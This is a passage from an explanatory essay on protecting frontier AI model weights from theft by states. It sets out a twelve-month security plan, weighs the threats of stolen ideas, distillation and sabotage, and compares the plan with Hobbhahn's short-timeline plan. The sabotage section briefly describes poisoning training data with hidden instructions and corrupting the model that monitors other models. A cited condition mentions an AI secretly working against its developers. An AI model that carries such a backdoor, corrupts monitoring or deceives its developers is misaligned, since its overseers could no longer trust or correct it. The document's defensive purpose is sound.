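The calculation doesn't hold if the state already has hidden access to the company's network. It could then take each new model as it appears, and the delay would protect only the first. Quick measures therefore have to include a search for existing intruders. The gap between public models may also understate the lead of an unreleased model, which can be well ahead of anything a company sells.

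Reproducing an old model also takes less computing power over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power, so a thief who takes two years to steal the weights may save very little compared with training an equivalent model.

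A stolen model can keep its value for longer if the thief uses it to speed up AI research. A company that steals a model to sell chatbot answers loses its advantage once it or a competitor builds something as good, but a laboratory that uses the model for research keeps the results. Suppose the model doubles the thief's research speed, and the thief would otherwise have built an equally good one six and a half months after the theft. In that time, the thief will do as much research as it would have done in 13 months without the model, and it will keep the extra six and a half months of progress after the model is obsolete.

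The developer is probably using the model in the same way. If its research now goes twice as fast, a rival working alone at the ordinary pace would need about 13 months to build a model as good as the stolen copy, rather than the six and a half months implied by today's gap.

Both effects depend on having chips for experiments as well as for running the model. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so a Chinese laboratory might gain much less than a doubling. Delaying the theft of a research model still has some value, since the thief loses a month of faster work for each month without it. But a five-month delay protects a model with a six-month lead better than one whose lead is growing.

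### Stolen research ideas

A state that can't get the weights may go after the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal research ideas and asked 20 experts how feasible each was. The experts rated recruiting staff and exploiting other human weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to top states. Employees can also give ideas away by accident at a conference or a party, and an outbound cap does nothing to stop that.

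Stolen methods can also stay useful for longer than stolen models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who stole the technique before its publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, even though the theft would not have given them a working model. Other ideas are worth stealing for only a few weeks, because another laboratory soon finds them independently.

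The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good training methods can save a lot of computing power and money but still require expensive servers. Its models V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A thief who stole such methods but had no such servers would have to sell the methods to someone who did.

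Some quick measures that protect weights also protect ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for ideas, and the third includes an insider threat program and separate network zones. The top two levels restrict researchers' travel and communication, and dividing knowledge between teams is central to the scheme. These restrictions affect far more people than a short access list for the weights does, so a company is likely to resist them more.

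### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model to imitate another by using the other model's answers, so it doesn't require a break-in. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that the technique has ordinary uses. For example, Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research.

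The US government accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission on a very large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that a White House memo described the use of proxy accounts to avoid detection. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies infer from the scale that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. These accusations come from a rival government, though three of its agencies made them jointly.

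Weight security barely affects this traffic. Ten billion tokens at 4 bytes each come to 40 GB, a fiftieth of the 2 TB file in the earlier examples. The public service, which sends a million tokens per second, produces that much in under three hours. Spread over a year, those tokens would be about 0.03 per cent of the service's output, so defenders have to rely on linking accounts and recognising suspicious questions.

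How much distillation helps a rival is disputed. Mahmood, in written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, said that Chinese companies use it to create near-frontier models without costly innovation. But the gap of six to eight months remains after almost two years of these campaigns, which suggests that distillation helps a rival follow closely but not catch up. This evidence is weak, because the shortage of chips also holds Chinese companies back, and they might be further behind without distillation.

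Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. A developer can prevent it without any new technology by keeping its best research model inside the company. A state that wants the model then has to steal the weights or infiltrate the company to use it.

### Sabotage

A state may decide that slowing a rival is easier than copying its work. A saboteur could add hidden instructions to training data, change a few lines of code so that a long training run fails, or corrupt the model a laboratory uses to monitor its other models. IAPS lists both sabotage and theft as dangers to frontier models.

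Network limits designed to prevent theft give little protection against sabotage, because a training cluster has to accept large amounts of outside data and a saboteur needs to bring in only a small file. Second reviewers, signed programs and comparison with a known-good copy make it harder to alter code, but they are less effective at protecting data, which nobody can yet screen reliably.

Sabotage that delays the leading company by two months narrows its lead by two months, as a successful theft might. But it doesn't advance the saboteur's own laboratory, which has to repeat the attack to keep the advantage. The worst outcome would be for someone to secretly change how a model behaves and for the developer to keep trusting it. A company that relaxes its monitoring because a model has behaved well would be especially vulnerable to this.

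### How much less than the weights

Supporters of weight security reply that none of these substitutes is as good as the file:

| What the attacker does | What they gain | What they still need | Effect of quick measures for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights | A working model at once, including one the developer never released | Chips to run it | Direct |
| Steals research ideas | Better models later, perhaps for several generations | Chips, data, engineers and months of training | Some, through vetting and separate zones |
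| Distils a public model | An imitation of part of its abilities | A model of their own to train, chips and many accounts | Almost none |
| Sabotages a rival | Time, but no model | A way to alter code or data | Some, through code review and signed programs |

The reply is strongest for a model that does research inside the company. Outsiders cannot distill it, and a thief who has only the ideas behind it still needs months of training on scarce chips. Limiting a state to stealing the ideas could therefore preserve much of the developer's lead when that lead matters most.

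The case for securing model weights is weaker for a product on public sale. Outsiders can already imitate many of the abilities that a commercial competitor wants, so securing the weights protects less of the product's value, although it still keeps a thief from removing the model's safeguards. The case is also weaker over several years against a state with plenty of chips, because a steady supply of good ideas may be worth more to it than any one model. A developer with only a few engineers to spare should protect the weights of its unreleased research models first, and limit who knows the full training method for their successors.

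## Drawing up a plan for a short deadline

In October 2026, a hypothetical developer expects to finish a model by the end of September 2027 and must protect it from theft by states. The company has 1,500 staff, of whom 400 can access its weights and 40 work in security. It trains models at a site it owns and runs a public service from a rented one. Its largest model is 2 TB. Its defences lie between SL2 and SL3, where the essay *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also places most laboratories.

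Within a year, the developer can aim for SL3 across the company and add some SL4 measures around the new model, but it cannot reach SL5. RAND generally advises organisations to finish one level before paying for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. However, it says an organisation that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to start the slow measures of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

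### Counting back from the first checkpoint

The developer has only eight months, until the end of May 2027, to get the training site's defences working. If training takes three months, and final adjustments and testing take one, the run starts in June, the ninth month. The defences have to work by then because engineers cannot safely rewire a cluster during a run, and the later checkpoints will be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

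The longest sequence of tasks that depend on one another takes all eight months. The company needs one month to find its copies of the weights, two to gather them, two to finish the tools that let researchers work without the files, one for an outside test and two for repairs. Losing a month at any step either delays training or leaves less time for repairs.

| Period | Step | What it depends on | Test that shows it is done |
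|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Give one executive the power to stop work | The chief executive's support | The executive orders a real job to stop, and it stops that day |
| Month 1 | Search both sites for intruders and copies | Logs, the landlord's cooperation | The search finds all ten dummy weight files that a tester hid in different formats |
| Month 1 | Remove unused access, require a second approval | Access logs | An administrator acting alone fails to copy a dummy file |
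| Months 2–3 | Gather the copies into one storage system per site | The list of copies | A new search finds no unlisted copy |
| Months 2–3 | Set up network zones and a loose outbound limit | Several weeks of traffic records | A research server cannot reach weight storage, and the gateway blocks a 2 TB dummy transfer |
| Months 2–3 | Open an internal text service for researchers | Engineers from product teams | Ten researchers do a normal week's work without the weight files |
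| Months 4–5 | Finish the other interfaces, cut access to 30 people | The text service, vetting | Testers who have the source code cannot extract more than the permitted amount |
| Months 4–6 | Run one internal model with confidential computing | A trial begun in month 2, a key server | The key server refuses an unlisted machine |
| Month 6 | Bring in an outside red team | Working defences, a contract signed in month 1 | The team reports every route it tried and how far it got |
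| Months 7–8 | Repair the faults, rehearse training under the new rules | The red team's report | The same attacks fail, and a two-week practice run finishes |
| Months 9–11 | Train the model with the network design frozen | The rehearsal | In monthly drills, analysts cut the connection before the whole dummy file has left |
| Month 12 | Move the finished model to a small isolated zone | The zone, tested in advance | A search finds only the copies on the approved list |

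### The first six months

The executive in charge needs the power to stop work because most of these steps interrupt research or product launches. RAND introduces a security team with that kind of authority at SL4, but this developer needs it sooner because it has no time to negotiate each step. The planner can test the chief executive's support by immediately asking for one unpopular measure, such as a ban on new copies of the weights during the search for existing ones. The ban also keeps the list of copies from going out of date before the search ends.

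The company should search for intruders before it issues new passwords and security keys, because an intruder who controls the login system could capture those too. It can start removing unused access on the first day. In this example, that cuts the number of people with access from 400 to 150.

For SL3, a company of this size needs 75 security staff, or 5 per cent of its workforce. Hiring another 35 with the right experience could take most of the year, so the developer has to move engineers from product teams, as Anthropic did in spring 2026. It should also book the red team immediately, because few teams can imitate a strong attacker.

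In the second and third months, the company gathers its copies of the weights before adding stronger protection, since each new measure has to cover every copy. It introduces the text service before the other interfaces because that service suits the most people. If the service lets 70 of the remaining 150 people give up direct access, the more difficult tools have to serve only 80. Engineers can set up the zones and the outbound limit together because both depend on the same traffic records.

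In the second month, the company also starts vetting the people likely to keep access, so that vetting is complete when the list shrinks to 30. It should not shorten the list until the replacement tools work. Reviewers need to look closely at tools written in a hurry, because these have had far fewer users than the public software they replace, and those users have had less time to find flaws.

The red team starts in the sixth month with an employee's login, and the company should expect it to succeed by at least one route. RAND says that from SL3 upward, a developer has to assume that attackers have unexpected access because they are insiders, know of undisclosed flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its builders have.

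### From the repairs to the finished model

After the repairs, engineers train a small model for two weeks under the new rules. They can also try a temporary hardware limit by loading all the training data in advance, then unplugging the site's fast outside connections and leaving one port that runs at 1 Mb/s. Copying out the 2 TB weight file would then take six months, although compressing it to four bits per weight could cut that to 46 days.

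Such a limit normally takes one to three years in a busy cluster. This one may take less time because it has to support only one job for three months. If the rehearsal shows that engineers can't repair faults through the slow connection, the developer has to rely on a software limit, which is easier to defeat.

The training run is the weakest part of the plan because thousands of accelerators hold readable weights for three months, and confidential computing is unproven at that scale. The developer can shorten the exposure by deleting old checkpoints during the run.

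When the model is finished, staff carry it on an encrypted drive to ten servers in a locked, alarmed room at the same site. They switch on confidential computing on the servers and connect the room to the rest of the company over a 100 kb/s link. The link can carry about 3,000 tokens per second, enough for several hundred people reading answers. Staff then delete the copies on the training cluster. The public service keeps running the older model.

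### Orders to place in the first month

Several slow measures will probably miss the September deadline, but the developer should order them in October 2026 because the model will have successors. RAND doubted in 2024 that the most advanced security work would happen unless someone asked for it.

| Order | What to send in month 1 | Likely arrival | Cost of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government clearances for some security staff | A request for a sponsor | June 2027 on average if the company already has a sponsor and a facility clearance, otherwise early 2028 or later | About a month |
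| Shielded racks, encryptors for links between sites | Specifications and purchase orders | October 2027 to October 2028 | About a month |
| A SCIF-type hall | The site, the concept and the construction security plan | October 2027 to October 2028, or later for a large cluster | About a month, or a rebuild if other contractors start without the security design |
| Accelerators with today's best protection | A purchase order that lists the security features | Depends on the supplier's queue | A place in the queue |
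| Security features that no current chip has | Written requirements to the chip vendor | About 2030 | Usually nothing, occasionally two years |

The last row depends on when a vendor settles the main features of its next design, which an outsider may not know. If the vendor introduces a new design every two years and the cut-off is equally likely to fall in any month, waiting one month carries a one in 24 chance of missing it and being delayed by 24 months. The average delay is therefore one month, but the actual risk is a small chance of a very long delay.

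Thiergart and colleagues want purchase contracts to list a chip's security features as functional requirements. The buyer can then refuse chips that lack them, whereas a vendor's informal assurance gives the buyer little to enforce. The developer can limit early spending by paying only for designs and reservations in the first month and deciding in the sixth month whether to build.

Delaying the quick measures adds more risk once the model exists. In the illustrative figures used earlier, a top state has about a 14 per cent chance of stealing an exposed model each month without these measures, and 7 per cent with them.

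### If the deadline is three months or thirty-six

| Part of the plan | Three months | Twelve months | Thirty-six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | One quick search | Full search, repeated monthly | Full search, repeated monthly |
| People with access | About 100, with some research stopped | About 30, with replacement tools | About 30, some of them with government clearances |
| Outbound limit | Loose, in software | Tight in software, hardware for the small zone and perhaps for the run | Hardware for the whole training site |
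| Confidential computing | A trial | One internal model, then the new model | The public service, perhaps training |
| Testing | A week by the company's own staff | One outside test, with two months for repairs | Several rounds, with time to redesign |
| Building | A locked room | A locked room with alarms | A shielded and accredited hall |
| Chips that meet the SL5 draft | No | No | Probably not |

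With three months left, the training run has already begun, so rewiring the cluster would interrupt it. The developer can still take the first month's steps and set a loose outbound limit. It has no time to build good replacement tools, so it has to stop research that needs direct access to the weights. OpenAI's response in August 2026 shows that a company can do this within weeks. The small zone is then the most valuable project, because a few existing servers in a locked room need no new chips and little construction.

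If the deadline is thirty-six months away, in September 2029, training would start in June 2029. A hall that takes two years would open in October 2028, leaving eight months for practice before training. A site for running models at SL5 might also be open by then, since Thiergart's target is May 2028. But the developer would probably still train the model on chips that do not meet the SL5 draft.

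Managers should still finish the quick measures in the first year, rather than use the longer deadline to postpone the whole plan, because the company will train other valuable models before 2029. The extra two years are best spent on construction and on learning to work under strict rules.

### Fallback choices

The executive in charge should write down in the first month which results will trigger a fallback, because by September 2027 the company will have spent a year on the model and its managers will find reasons to release it. One rule might be that training cannot start while any route the red team used to reach the weights remains open. Another might be that the model stays inside the company until the outbound limits have passed three drills in a row.

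Keeping the most capable model internal reduces the company's sales but takes no extra time, and it helps protect against distillation and bulk copying, as described earlier. It doesn't make a state less interested in stealing the model, since a model that speeds up research is valuable even without customers.

Running the model only in the small zone protects it better, but 80 accelerators cannot do the work of a large automated laboratory. The zone suits evaluations, difficult research questions and security work. A company that wants thousands of copies of the model to run experiments has to give up most of that use or move the model to a larger, less secure cluster. Nevo's proposed pilot sites could eventually host such a model in an emergency, but a developer with a twelve-month deadline can't count on one being open in time.

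Delaying training is worthwhile when the remaining security work can be finished quickly. Three more months could allow a second red-team test and its repairs, but would not be enough to build a shielded hall or develop a new chip. If an hour on one accelerator is worth $3, leaving 10,000 of them idle for a month costs about $22 million. The accelerators could do other work for much of that time, so the larger loss is probably the lead that a competitor gains.

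Government help takes the longest to arrange, so the developer should ask for it in the first month. Nevo says each of his proposals would be useful even before a national programme exists. The developer could start by requesting threat warnings and the National Security Agency's methods for auditing code. It could also ask for tamper protection technology, though the government has been reluctant to share some of this technology because it is sensitive.

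Companies may hesitate to involve government agencies because agencies that help protect a model could later expect a say in how the company uses it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says government involvement will probably be necessary but carries its own risks. Asking agencies for warnings and tests commits a developer to much less than moving its model into a government building.

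### What the plan costs in research

Without published measurements of how much such restrictions slow research, a simple formula can at least show what the loss from approvals depends on:

*extra time per experiment* = *share needing approval* × *average wait* / *normal length*

Suppose an experiment normally takes two days and 30 per cent of experiments need an approval. Research takes 7.5 per cent longer if the average wait for approval is half a day, and 45 per cent longer if it is three days. If interfaces reduce the share of experiments needing approval to 5 per cent, research takes only 7.5 per cent longer even with the three-day wait.

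Isolation affects fewer people but slows each of them more. If 30 of 300 researchers lose half their output, the laboratory loses 5 per cent of its research output. The loss could be larger, because colleagues may depend on them to repair failed runs.

Staff who can't meet their deadlines will look for ways around the rules. A researcher may save a checkpoint on a test server to avoid another access request, or borrow a colleague's login. Punishing people for this is likely to make them hide it better. The company learns more by tracking exceptions, unlisted copies and waiting times each month. If unlisted copies keep appearing in one team, its tools probably don't support its work.

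The executive in charge can also promise that staff will answer nine in ten requests within four working hours, and add people to the approval team when it misses that target. Emergency exceptions should expire after a day, because otherwise the company will have dozens of forgotten temporary permissions by June.

### How published proposals differ

The best-known request for such a plan is *What's the short timeline plan?* by Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He imagines a company that expects to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 and will accept no more than three months' delay. His two minimum conditions for avoiding catastrophe are that the model weights are secure and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against its developers.

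Hobbhahn sets SL4 as the minimum by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. The worked plan moves some protections into hardware, but it falls short of SL4 because it doesn't create the four independent layers or complete the advanced insider threat program. By his standard, the developer should not have such a model in September 2027 unless it can close those gaps first.

In a reply to the post, Brass argues that even a company at SL4 should expect its weights to be stolen if one of the most capable states makes the theft a top priority. A planner who aims for SL4 is therefore assuming that no such state will do so.

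Hobbhahn and the worked plan largely agree on timing. He thinks a company probably cannot implement all of the SL5 recommendations within two to three years, so it has to choose among them, and he warns that development of some measures has to start years before they seem necessary. He does not say in what order to implement the measures. He says he is not a security expert and invites someone who is to propose a concrete strategy.

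His most specific suggestion is to give the security team each new model about three months before outside customers get it, so that the team can use it to attack and repair the company's own systems. This would delay the example developer's public release to the end of December 2027. The repairs would still come too late to protect the training run, so the team should use the company's existing models for the same work from the first month.

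Hobbhahn also doubts that a company can build a strong enough safety culture in so little time. He compares the culture he wants to a military's, and concludes that a realistic plan would restrict most employees even if that makes them unhappy. The worked plan tightly restricts access to the weights but lets most researchers use the model through interfaces. Fewer employees should quit as a result, but the plan gives less protection to research ideas, which Hobbhahn also wants to secure.

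He admits an inconsistency in his plan that also applies here. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse the other sacrifices. One commenter on the post proposes assuming instead that technical measures will not be enough and that the US government has to improve security and restrain the race between companies. A developer cannot carry out that version alone, but it can prepare by keeping records and plans that an agency could take over.

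The SL5 Task Force's first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only requirements that take years and leaves the detailed mapping of existing high-security controls to later versions. It is a good guide to what to order in the first month, but a developer that followed only this draft until 2028 could own a shielded hall and still have old checkpoints on a test server.

### Common planning errors

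Buying expensive security hardware while stray copies of the weights remain is a mistake. Suppose a company has one main copy of its weights and five forgotten ones, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 74 per cent. If a new facility cuts the risk to the main copy to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 68 per cent. Deleting the five forgotten copies instead cuts it to 20 per cent.

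Plans also go wrong when managers count policies as controls, because a policy works only if everyone obeys it. A storage system that blocks transfers of weights to laptops also stops people who would ignore a rule against them. RAND's SL3 includes enforcing security policies through code instead of relying on staff to comply. A planner can test each item marked finished by having someone try to break the rule with a dummy file, and should treat the item as unfinished if the attempt succeeds and nobody notices.

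When earlier work runs late, testing is usually the first thing to be cut, because a cancelled test leaves no visible gap. In the worked plan, managers could move the red-team test from March to May and still report that it took place before training. But nobody can rewire the cluster during the training run, so repairs would have to wait until September, and the defences around the weights would have known weaknesses all summer. If the schedule slips, the developer should keep the two months for repairs and either drop a less important measure or start training later.
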